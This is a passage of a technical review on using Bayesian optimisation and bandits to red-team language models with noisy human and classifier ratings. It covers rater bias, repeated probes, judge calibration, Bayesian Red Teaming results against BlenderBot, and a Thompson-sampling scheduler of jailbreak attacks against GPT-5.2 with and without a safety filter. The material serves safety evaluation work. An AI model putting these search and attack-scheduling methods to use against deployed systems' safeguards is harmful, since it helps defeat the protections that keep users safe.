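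$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20^2}{10}+0.15^2+\frac{0.10^2}{10}}=0.17.$$

If ten people rate one output each, all three parts shrink and the error is 0.085. Software that assumes independent errors would report 0.085 in both cases. With one rater, the error cannot fall below 0.15, however many outputs that person rates.

This shared error cancels if one person rates every probe with the same leniency, but not if different people rate different parts of the pool. If one person rates the probes about nurses and another rates those about sunscreen, the difference in their leniency has a standard deviation of 0.21. More ratings from the same two people would not remove this difference, and the search would favour the topic with the stricter rater.

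Researchers who optimise simulations face a similar problem. Pearce, Poloczek and Branke (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization Allowing for Common Random Numbers*, consider simulations in which a random seed sets the scenario, such as the times and places at which patients need an ambulance. Some scenarios are hard for every design, and some favour particular designs. Their model separates these effects, and it fits raters well if each rater takes the place of a seed:

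$$y=f(x)+o_j+b_j(x)+\varepsilon.$$

Here $o_j$ is the overall shift from rater $j$, $b_j(x)$ is that rater's particular reaction to probes like $x$, and $\varepsilon$ is independent error. The covariance between two scores is $k(x,x')$, plus $\eta^2+k_b(x,x')$ if the same rater gave both, where $\eta^2$ is the variance of the overall shifts and $k_b$ is a second kernel. All the errors remain Gaussian, so the exact formulas for the surrogate still apply.

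Suppose two unrelated probes score 0.7 and 0.3, and each true score has a prior standard deviation of 0.2. With the variances above, the model predicts a gap of 0.18 between the true scores if one person rated both probes, and 0.14 if a different person rated each. The predicted gap is larger with one rater because a difference in leniency cannot explain why the scores differ.

Plain expected improvement is calculated only for the probe, so it cannot be used to choose a rater. Pearce and colleagues use the knowledge gradient to choose a design and a seed together. They show that the same approach works when only tested designs are eligible, as in generalised expected improvement. A red team could therefore use either rule to choose both a probe and a rater.

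If raters differed only by an overall shift in leniency, the team would need just one of them. Pearce and colleagues prove a similar result for seeds, but their experiments show the danger of relying on it. In an inventory simulation, reusing seeds raised the profit reached after 500 runs from 109 to about 120, whether or not the model included the $b_j$ term. In an ambulance simulation, the search using a model without that term never tried a new seed after the first five. After 1,000 runs, its average journey time was 1.8% longer than with a method that ignored shared errors, while including the term made journeys 1.3% faster than with that method. A red team that modelled only leniency could make the same mistake and choose the probe that a few particular raters dislike most.

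If the team assigns each output to a rater at random, leniency has no systematic connection to topic, which protects the team even if its model is imperfect. With five raters who each score 40 outputs from unrelated probes, the team can estimate each person's leniency relative to the group to within about 0.05, compared with the original spread of 0.15. If each rater handled a separate topic, the team could not tell a strict rater from a dangerous topic. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend related statistical models that divide the variation in benchmark results among its sources in the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*.

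Raters may also become stricter over time, but *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that rating models usually assume that the order in which a person rates things has no effect. In a sequential search, growing strictness can look like progress, because later probes are expected to elicit less safe outputs. If raters score some early outputs again in later sessions, the team can model the change as a separate shift for each rater in each week.

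### Repeating a probe or trying a new one

With 200 runs, a team has to decide how many to spend on repeats. Suppose the probes are unrelated, with true scores that average 0.3 and have a standard deviation of 0.2. The team runs each probe the same number of times and reports the one with the highest average. The expected true score of the reported probe is:

| Design | Noise of 0.2 per run | Noise of 0.5 per run |
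|---|---|---|
| 200 probes, 1 run each | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 100 probes, 2 runs each | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 50 probes, 4 runs each | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 20 probes, 10 runs each | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 10 probes, 20 runs each | 0.60 | 0.57 |

When the noise is as large as the spread of true scores, two runs per probe are slightly better than one. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, which is typical of yes-or-no scores for a probe that fails half the time, about ten runs per probe are best. Designs close to the best one perform almost as well, so the team doesn't need a precise estimate of the noise to choose a reasonable number of runs. Repeating every probe equally also wastes runs, because most repeats go to probes that already look harmless. A sequential rule can reserve repeats for the leading candidates.

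Most research on replication in computer experiments has a different goal, which is to predict the whole function accurately. For a pool of probes, the total drop in posterior variance from one more run of $x$ is

$$\sum_{x'}\frac{k_n(x',x)^2}{\sigma_n^2(x)+r(x)}.$$

In the noisy four-probe example, this comes to 0.0091 for a repeat of A, 0.0167 for C and 0.0200 for D, so the team should try a new probe. If single runs of C and D had a noise standard deviation of 0.5, their values would fall to 0.0043 and 0.0055, and repeating A would be best. Binois and colleagues prove more generally that a repeat is better than any new location if the noise there is high enough.

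They also found that looking several runs ahead tends to favour replication. In a one-dimensional example with 500 runs, one of their two most accurate designs used only 60 locations and repeated some as many as 30 times. In an epidemic simulation, designs with many repeats predicted the average outcome about as accurately as designs with almost none, and estimated the uncertainty better. Other things being equal, the best number of repeats at a location is roughly proportional to the standard deviation of its noise. A probe that fails half the time should therefore get about 3.6 times as many runs as one that fails 2% of the time.

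Studies of human ratings seem to disagree about how many ratings to collect per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) finds that rating documents once each gives more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that, for a fixed total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item can make comparisons between two models more reproducible. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also favours more ratings per item, together with measures that use the whole distribution of ratings.

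The choice of measure probably explains part of the disagreement. When the goal is an average over many items, rating a new item reduces the error from differences between items and from differences between ratings, while rating the same item again reduces only the second. Measuring how people's ratings of an item are distributed requires several ratings of that item. None of these studies looked for the single worst item, a task that requires both a wide search and a reliable check of the top candidates.

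A team that repeats a probe should pool all the results. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) tests whether a prompt's pass rate is below a threshold, using 128 responses. A single estimate from all 128 gave more reproducible decisions than four separate tests of 32 responses each that all had to agree.

### A judge whose errors do not average out

Repeated runs cannot correct a judge's consistent mistakes, so a more precise search gets better at finding probes that the judge overrates. Suppose real harm in a pool of 5,000 probes is normally distributed with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The judge's average error on each probe is also normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, and is independent of real harm. A search with unlimited runs would choose a probe with a judged score of about 0.82 but a real harm of only about 0.56, while the most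 harmful probe in the pool would have a real harm of about 0.67. Half of the difference between the chosen probe's judged score and the pool average is judge error, even though the judge is unbiased across the pool.

The remedy is to calibrate the judge against labels from people the team trusts. The correction has to vary from probe to probe, because subtracting one constant from all the scores would leave the choice of probe unchanged. The team can collect trusted labels for some of the outputs the judge has scored, including some that it rated worst, and fit a Gaussian process to the differences between those labels and the judge's scores.

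Sachdeva and Boudol provide evidence that a simple correction would fall short. They held fixed a harm scale estimated from human ratings and measured how each language model departed from it. All nine models reported signs of hate speech in comments more readily than the median human. After allowing for this overall difference, the models generally gave high ratings on dehumanisation, violence and genocide less readily than expected. Their strictness also depended on which group a comment targeted, with significant departures in 82 of 126 combinations of model and group. Reversing the order of the questions made four models significantly more lenient. A team should therefore calibrate its judge with exactly the instructions it will use in the search.

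### Combining cheap and trusted judges

Calibration can continue throughout the search if the surrogate includes both the trusted judge and the cheap one. Frazier calls this multi-information source optimisation, and gives the example of testing an aircraft wing with one slow, accurate simulator or several fast ones that have different biases. For a red team, the surrogate would predict the trusted judge's true score for every probe, along with the difference between the two judges. Each rating from the cheap judge then changes the prediction of the trusted score, with a larger change where the judges usually agree.

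Ordinary expected improvement cannot use this model. A cheap rating never produces a new best score from the trusted judge, so the formula gives it a value of zero and the search always chooses the trusted judge. Frazier notes that the knowledge gradient works directly because it assigns value to any rating that could improve the final choice. The generalised rule can do the same if the team is willing to report a probe that only the cheap judge has rated. Dividing each rating's value by its cost lets the rule choose between judges.

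A biased judge can still be very useful. Suppose trusted true scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the cheap judge's average error has a standard deviation of 0.1. Unlimited cheap ratings of a probe would reduce the uncertainty in its trusted score from 0.2 to 0.089. With the rating errors from the earlier example, matching this would take about seven human ratings, each from a different person on a different output. Cheap ratings are therefore a good way to narrow the pool, but the team needs more than about seven human ratings of a finalist to estimate its score more precisely than unlimited cheap ratings would allow. This calculation treats each probe separately. If the judge makes the same mistake on many similar probes, their cheap scores will repeat the error instead of correcting it.

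Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how often to pay for the better judge when the goal is an average score. Let $G$ be the cheap rating of an output and $H$ the trusted one, with costs $c_g$ and $c_h$. The evaluator collects $G$ every time and $H$ with probability $p$. Whenever $H$ is available, the evaluator adds $(H-G)/p$ to the cheap rating, which removes the bias on average. If $D$ is the average of $(H-G)^2$, the best probability is

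$$p=\sqrt{\frac{c_g}{c_h}\cdot\frac{D}{\text{Var}(H)-D}}.$$

If trusted ratings cost 20 times as much as the cheap judge's and $D$ is a quarter of the variance of $H$, the evaluator should buy trusted ratings for about 13% of outputs. The final estimate then has 48% of the variance it would have if the same money were spent on trusted ratings alone. The cheap judge is not worth using once $D$ reaches $c_h/(c_h+c_g)$ of the variance of $H$, or about 95% in this example.

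Angelopoulos and colleagues also let the probability of collecting a trusted rating vary between outputs. The best policy collects trusted ratings more often where the cheap judge is likely to be wrong, and always collects one when the judge's expected error is large enough. A team looking for the worst probe, however, has little reason to pay for a trusted rating just because the cheap judge is unreliable. If the probe would look fairly harmless even after a large correction, the rating is unlikely to change the final choice. The knowledge gradient therefore directs trusted ratings to probes that could still turn out to be the worst.

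## Tests on real systems, from red-teaming to human tasting

Several groups have run searches of this kind on chatbots, on an aircraft detector and on food. Nobody knew the true scores in advance, so most of these tests report failure counts or average ratings instead of regret.

### Bayesian Red Teaming

The most thorough test on chatbots is Bayesian Red Teaming, which Lee and colleagues published in 2023. Its target models are now old, and the main one was BlenderBot-3B, a chatbot with 3 billion parameters. An automated classifier scored each exchange from −1 to 1, and any score above 0 counted as a failure. The probe pools ranged from 63,000 probes taken from dialogue datasets to a million questions written by a language model.

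To find many different failures, the search maximised

$$f(x)-\lambda\,g(x),$$

where $f(x)$ is the classifier's score and $g(x)$ measures how much of the probe's wording overlaps with the failures found so far. The program can compute $g$ from the text without running the probe, so the penalty lowers the posterior mean and leaves the posterior standard deviation alone. The weight $\lambda$ rose by 1% a round while the failures were too alike and fell again once they were varied enough. Overlap in wording is only a rough measure of variety, since two differently worded probes can expose the same weakness.

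The incumbent was

$$\max_i\big[\min(f(x_i),0)-\lambda\,g(x_i)\big],$$

which treats every failure as if it had only just reached the threshold. To see the effect of this cap, ignore the penalty and suppose the worst score so far is 0.9. One candidate has a predicted score of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and another has a predicted score of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.5. With an ordinary incumbent of 0.9, their expected improvements are 0.0001 and 0.009, so the search runs the second candidate, which has a 54% chance of being a failure. With the incumbent capped at 0, the values are 0.31 and 0.23. The search now runs the first candidate, which has a 93% chance of being a failure.

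Each search began with 50 random probes and then ran ten at a time. To fill a batch, the program took the 200 untested probes with the highest expected improvement and picked ten whose predictions were not too closely related. It fitted the surrogate to at most 1,000 past results, because inverting a larger matrix would have been slow, and chose results spread out over the embedding space.

With a budget of 20,000 runs against BlenderBot-3B, the share of runs that produced a failure was:

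| Pool | Probes in pool | Random choice | Ranking by a cheap score | Basic search | Search using the cheap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written by Bloom | 1,000,000 | 0.8% | 7.8% | 10.3% | 12.4% |
| Questions written by OPT-66B | 500,000 | 4.2% | 41.5% | 11.4% | 52.5% |
| ConvAI2 | 116,000 | 1.1% | 4.8% | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 63,000 | 2.8% | 6.5% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
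| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 63,000 | 25.2% | 57.2% | 50.2% | 57.5% |

(Bloom and OPT-66B are language models, and the other three pools are dialogue datasets.)

The basic search beat random choice on every pool, by a factor of 13 on the first. Ranking the probes by classifier score was a stronger baseline. This method applies the offensiveness classifier to the text of each probe, without running the target model, and then tests the model on the 20,000 probes with the highest scores. It doesn't use the results to choose later probes, yet it beat the basic search on three of the five pools. Adding the text score to the embedding let the search match or beat the ranking on every pool, but on Bot Adversarial Dialogue the gain was only 0.3 percentage points.

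Some of these ties reflect the size of the pool. If 2.8% of the 63,000 probes in Empathetic Dialogues are failures, the pool contains about 1,760 of them, so even a perfect search could not have a failure rate above 8.8% over 20,000 runs. The search that used the easily computed score found about 1,440. On ConvAI2 the limit is about 6.4%. The ranking and the search did differ on the two large pools, where they had much more room to do so.

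The ranking also depends on offensive probes drawing offensive answers, which they don't always do. In a test on stored GPT-3 outputs, with toxicity as the score and a budget of 10,000, the ranking did worse than random choice (24.0% against 34.1%), while the basic search reached 50.6%. A team with a predictor of harm that is quick to run should try ranking its pool first, but should also check the predictor on a random sample.

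None of these budgets was close to 200 runs. In the Bloom pool, the 50 initial random probes have a 67% chance of including no failures. In that case, a yes-or-no judge would return 50 identical scores, but graded classifier scores would still give the surrogate something to learn from, because some safe answers score closer to the threshold than others.

### How much noise Bayesian Red Teaming faced

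Most of these tests had very little noise. The dialogue models always chose the most probable next word, except for two chatbots based on GPT-3.5. The GPT-3 outputs and their scores came from an existing dataset. Repeating a probe would therefore usually have returned the same score, and the search never ran a probe twice.

Lee and colleagues' formulas for the posterior mean and variance have no noise term. Their software may still have included one, since they used a standard BoTorch model, which estimates the noise level from the data unless the user supplies it. In a test with exact scores, such a term mostly accounts for jumps in score between similar probes that the kernel cannot explain.

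The cap would help if the scores were noisy, because a lucky score of 0.9 would count as only 0 in the incumbent. But it cannot distinguish a lucky failure from a reliable one. Both go on the list after one run and push the search away from similarly worded probes.

For the two GPT-3.5 chatbots, Lee and colleagues followed OpenAI's decoding instructions, which may have left the answers partly random. With 5,000 runs on the Bot Adversarial Dialogue pool, the basic search raised the failure rate from 35.5% to 76.3% on one chatbot and from 10.7% to 40.4% on the other. Any randomness therefore didn't prevent the search from finding many more failures. Nobody reran those failures to see how often they recurred.

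Lee and colleagues checked for classifier errors by taking 500 random test cases from one search on ConvAI2 and asking three crowd workers to vote on each exchange. The search used a version of their method that also edits the probes it picks. The classifier had flagged 224 of the exchanges, and the workers agreed with 131 of those flags (58%). For two rival methods, which used a language model to write new probes, the workers agreed with 38% and 28% of the flags. Lee and colleagues concluded that their search had not badly overfitted to the classifier.

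In the same counts, the workers judged 37% of the search's exchanges offensive, compared with about 10% for each rival. That difference alone would raise the share of the search's flags that prove correct, because there were more real failures to flag. Among the exchanges that the workers judged harmless, the classifier flagged 93 of 314 (30%) from the search, but only 8% and 14% of those from the rivals. The search therefore found more real failures, but also harmless exchanges that the classifier was unusually likely to get wrong. Borderline exchanges, on which people disagree too, could explain part of this higher error rate.

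Lee and colleagues suggested using human annotators, either as the judge or alongside the classifier, but left both ideas to future work.

### Searching with pass-or-fail results

*AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) tested image-recognition systems instead of chatbots. A language model proposes each test by choosing one keyword from each of several categories, such as season, weather and background. Each test returns a pass or a fail, and the program fits one Gaussian process per category to the results so far. On a fixed share of steps, a rule based on these Gaussian processes overrides the language model's choice.

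As printed, the rule multiplies each test's predicted chance of failure by how common that situation is in operation and picks the test with the highest product, which is not expected improvement. The discussion of the results describes the rule as picking the most uncertain test, so it isn't clear which version produced the results.

The first experiment used handwritten digits from 0 to 9 in ten colours. Martin and colleagues removed one digit, one colour or ten random digit-colour combinations from the training data, then searched for the resulting failures. The search worked much better when a whole digit or colour was missing. One would expect this with a separate Gaussian process for each category, because such a model can learn that every 7 fails but not that only red 3s and green 8s do. A medical chatbot that fails only when a nurse asks about children's doses would cause the same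 difficulty.

The second experiment tested a system that detects other aircraft from a plane's camera, with 1,440 combinations of time, cloud, background, season and weather. Overriding the language model with the Gaussian processes found failures faster than overriding it with random tests, and found many more failures than never overriding it. In the digit experiment, with only 100 combinations, the two kinds of override performed about equally.

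Letting the language model query the Gaussian processes itself, without any override, worked much worse. Martin and colleagues suggest repeated tests as one possible reason. But an image generator produced the aircraft pictures, so the same keywords could yield a different picture and a different result. Testing the same keywords again would therefore provide information, but the method has no way to assign a value to it. Fitting an ordinary Gaussian process to pass-or-fail results also gives the misleading uncertainties that a binomial model avoids.

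### A bandit as the rival

A team may not need a kernel when it has few options and can try each one many times. A bandit algorithm keeps a separate estimate for each option and balances using the best one against learning about the others. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) compares bandits with fixed rankings for a library of 30 known attacks. For each harmful request in a benchmark, the tester makes up to five attempts and stops at the first success.

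The bandit used Thompson sampling, with a beta distribution for each attack's success rate. For example, an attack that succeeded 60% of the time in earlier tests starts with a Beta(4, 3) distribution, which has a mean of 57%. Before each request, the program draws one random value from every attack's distribution and tries the attacks in order of those values, highest first. Attacks with little data have wide distributions, so their values are sometimes high enough for them to be tried early. A success adds one to the first parameter and a failure adds one to the second. After five straight failures, the distribution in the example becomes Beta(4, 8), with a mean of 33%.

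This model suits yes-or-no scores exactly, and it treats every result as noisy from the start. Whether it beat a fixed ranking depended on how well the earlier success rates still applied:

| Target model | Fixed ranking, first attempt | Thompson sampling, first attempt | Fixed ranking, five attempts | Thompson sampling, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 43% | 77% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 with a safety filter | 3% | 5% | 19% | 25% |
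| Gemma-4-26B | 59% | 50% | 90% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92% | 86% | 99% | 99% |

On the last two models, the old ranking was already good, and the bandit's random draws sometimes displaced the best attack. With the filter in place, the old ranking was badly out of date. Even there, results for Thompson sampling varied by 7 percentage points depending on the order of the requests, slightly more than its average gain. The bandit helped most clearly when testers had no earlier success rates. In that case, on GPT-5.2 without the filter, it succeeded within five attempts for 64% of requests, compared with 19% for trying attacks in random order.

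Combining feedback with a language model's judgement of which attack suited which request gave the highest success rates on GPT-5.2. With the filter, it reached 35% within five attempts. Descriptions of the options partly served the purpose of a kernel in Bayesian optimisation, because they gave information about untried pairings of attack and request.

The success rates that the bandit learns differ somewhat from the attacks' overall success rates. An attack in fifth place is tried only on requests where the first four failed, so its measured success rate is lower than it would be on a random set of requests.

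The medical team could not simply replace its Gaussian process with this bandit, because it has too few runs per probe. On GPT-5.2, Thompson sampling made about 2.5 attempts per request, which gave each attack an average of about eight tries over 100 requests. The medical team's 200 runs over 5,000 probes would average 0.04 tries per probe, so nearly every beta distribution would stay unchanged. A bandit becomes practical if the team groups the probes into perhaps 20 topics and lets the bandit choose the topic, but the team then needs another way to pick a probe within that topic.

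### Cookies, yogurt and photographs

Human ratings are noisier than a fixed classifier's scores. The best-known search to use human ratings as its objective is described in *Bayesian Optimization for a Better Dessert* (Kochanski, Golovin and colleagues, 2017). The team used a Gaussian process and expected improvement to choose recipes for chocolate chip cookies. They baked 144 recipes, 90 at Google's office in Pittsburgh and 54 at its headquarters in Mountain View, California.

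The tastings reduced noise mainly by averaging many ratings. About 31 people returned forms at each Pittsburgh tasting, and each rated about ten of the 12 recipes in the batch, so each recipe got roughly 26 ratings. In Mountain View the median was 56 ratings per recipe. If individual ratings vary with a standard deviation of one point, an average of 56 has a standard error of 0.13, and the highest average among 54 equally good recipes would be only about 0.3 points too high. Averaging over tasters did not reduce error from variation in the baking, such as leaving a recipe in the oven too long.

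The Pittsburgh tasters first ate a control cookie and then scored the others relative to it. This reduced the effect of the weather, the day and how generously each taster tended to score. In Mountain View, people took cookies with their lunch and rated them on an absolute scale at the exit, so a control was impractical. A red team can adapt the Pittsburgh method by including the same reference outputs in every rating session.

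The Pittsburgh office's best recipes contained cayenne pepper, while the California office's had little or none and much less sugar. Both the tasters and the procedure differed between the offices. In California, the dough spent a night in the refrigerator and people ate the cookies as an ordinary dessert. Tasters within Pittsburgh also disagreed about cayenne, and Kochanski and colleagues called optimising the overall average a limitation of their design. They also found it hard to get good tastiness scores, because a scale needs enough levels to be expressive but few enough for people to use it consistently.

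The study produced good cookies, but its evidence for the search method is weaker. Kochanski and colleagues measured progress by the peak of the fitted surrogate, which in Mountain View was 1.8 standard deviations above the expected score of random recipes. They did not run a random search or a second acquisition function for comparison, and they say that these figures don't measure the search's efficiency.

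A more recent food study, *Expert-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Protein Design* (2026), searched for yogurt and cottage cheese recipes with a budget of 30 recipes, which is closer to what a small red team could manage. Tasting panels judged the recipes. A language-model agent first cut a catalogue of about 88,000 ingredients to seven for the yogurt and nine for the cottage cheese. The computer took less than a minute to choose each batch, which then took about four hours to make in the laboratory. When making a batch takes so much longer than choosing it, a slower acquisition function is worth using if it saves even one batch.

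The largest test with human raters used a noise-tolerant rule but did not test whether it was needed. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026, written in 2022), Ou, Mayer and colleagues had 360 people tune either text summaries or the colours of photographs to their own taste. Each person used one of six ways of giving feedback, from rating one result at a time to arranging several on a labelled scale. The searches based on ratings began with four rounds of spread-out settings, then used a form of expected improvement designed for noisy scores, and stopped after at most 20 rounds.

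Ratings rose as the searches went on. People who rated results one at a time gave lower ratings than people who arranged several on the scale, and they needed more rounds than people who compared two. The optimiser also varied with the kind of feedback, which could explain some of these differences.

Rising ratings also don't prove that results improved. The summaries became shorter, as the task required, but standard measures of their overlap with a human-written summary did not improve significantly. Each person was both the rater and the intended user, so differences between raters could not distort a search, as they could for a red team whose raters judge harm to other people.

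### Does repeating probes guide a search better?

One red-teaming experiment did vary the amount of noise. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) ran 384 probes 50 times each against a target model with random outputs. Most probes rarely succeeded, but a minority succeeded often. They then ran an automated search for better probes, guided either by success rates over 50 runs or by the results of single runs. Both searches improved on the starting point, and the one guided by success rates improved more.

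The experiment confirms that a single yes-or-no result can mislead a search. It does not show that repeating probes is the best use of a fixed number of runs, because measuring the success rates took 19,200 runs and the single results took only 384. A fair comparison would have used the other 18,816 runs to test new probes. The search also worked by giving examples to a language model, so the benefit may be larger or smaller with a Gaussian process, which can pool single results from similar probes.

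Nobody seems to have published the comparison that would show red-teamers whether an exact-score rule or a noise-tolerant rule works better. Both rules would need to search the same pool of safety probes with the same budget, and human raters would score the probes. Bayesian Red Teaming used safety probes, but their scores had hardly any noise. The cookie study tested only one rule, though its human ratings were noisy. A comparison would also have to repeat each search many times, since a single pair of searches could differ by luck. With 200 ratings per search and 20 searches for each rule, it would take 8,000 human ratings, plus more to find out which of the chosen probes were actually the worst.

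### Why the failure rate of a search is not the failure rate in use

On the Bloom pool, 10.3% of the basic search's runs were failures, compared with 0.8% of random runs. Both used the same target model, pool and judge, so the 10.3% mostly measures how good the search was at finding failures.

The second figure describes the pool, which may not resemble ordinary use. Random probes from Bot Adversarial Dialogue failed 25.2% of the time against the same chatbot, because people had written many of them to provoke bad answers. If $w(x)$ is the share of real conversations that resemble probe $x$, and $p(x)$ is the probe's failure probability, the rate in use is

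$$\sum_x w(x)\,p(x).$$

A search for failures says something about which $p(x)$ are large and nothing about $w(x)$.

Suppose the medical team runs 50 random probes, one of which fails, and then 150 chosen ones, of which 45 fail. Combining all 200 results gives a failure rate of 23%. The estimate for the whole pool of probes comes from the random ones alone and is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 11%.

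Pollsters can correct for deliberately oversampling a group by weighting each answer by one over its chance of selection, but this doesn't work for probes chosen by expected improvement. The method always runs the candidate with the highest value, so every other probe has no chance of selection at that step, and weighting can't make up for results that could never have been observed. The team could instead average the surrogate's predictions over the whole pool, weighting each probe by how often it comes up in real use. The way the search chose its probes doesn't bias this average if the Gaussian process is right, but an error in the kernel carries over to the predictions for thousands of untested probes. A separate random sample, preferably of real conversations, is safer.

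Comparing two chatbots by their search results can also mislead. On the OPT-66B pool, random probes failed 4.2% of the time on BlenderBot-3B and 5.9% of the time on GODEL-large, a ratio of 1.4. Probes chosen by the basic search failed 11.4% and 40.8% of the time, a ratio of 3.6. GODEL-large was only a little worse on the pool as a whole, but its failures were much easier for the search to find. Ease of discovery matters if the concern is a determined attacker, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users will see a failure.

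### Scoring the worst probes again

The search picks its final probes partly for their high scores, so those scores overstate the harm. The team should rerun each probe before reporting it and use only the new scores.

Retesting flagged probes needn't take many runs. Suppose the team runs 130 probes once each with a yes-or-no judge, and 120 of them fail 5% of the time while the other ten fail 60% of the time. On average the first run flags six of each kind, and one result per probe isn't enough to tell them apart. Running each flagged probe five more times adds 60 runs, for a total of 190. If the team keeps the probes that fail at least twice in those five runs, it keeps 91% of the flagged probes that have the 60% failure rate and only 2% of those that have the 5% rate. It still misses the four or so high-failure probes that passed their first run.

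Fresh scores become biased once the team uses them to select a probe. If six probes each fail 60% of the time and each gets five fresh runs, the highest observed failure rate averages 86%. To name one worst probe and state its failure rate, the team must therefore either run that probe again or report a posterior mean that accounts for all the runs and all the finalists.

The new scores should come from new outputs, since rating an old transcript again can't show whether the harmful answer was rare. They should also come from a different judge, because the old one would repeat its consistent mistakes. Human raters are a natural choice when only a handful of finalists remain. The team can mix the finalists' outputs with ordinary ones and not tell the raters which are which, since raters who expect harmful outputs might score them more harshly.
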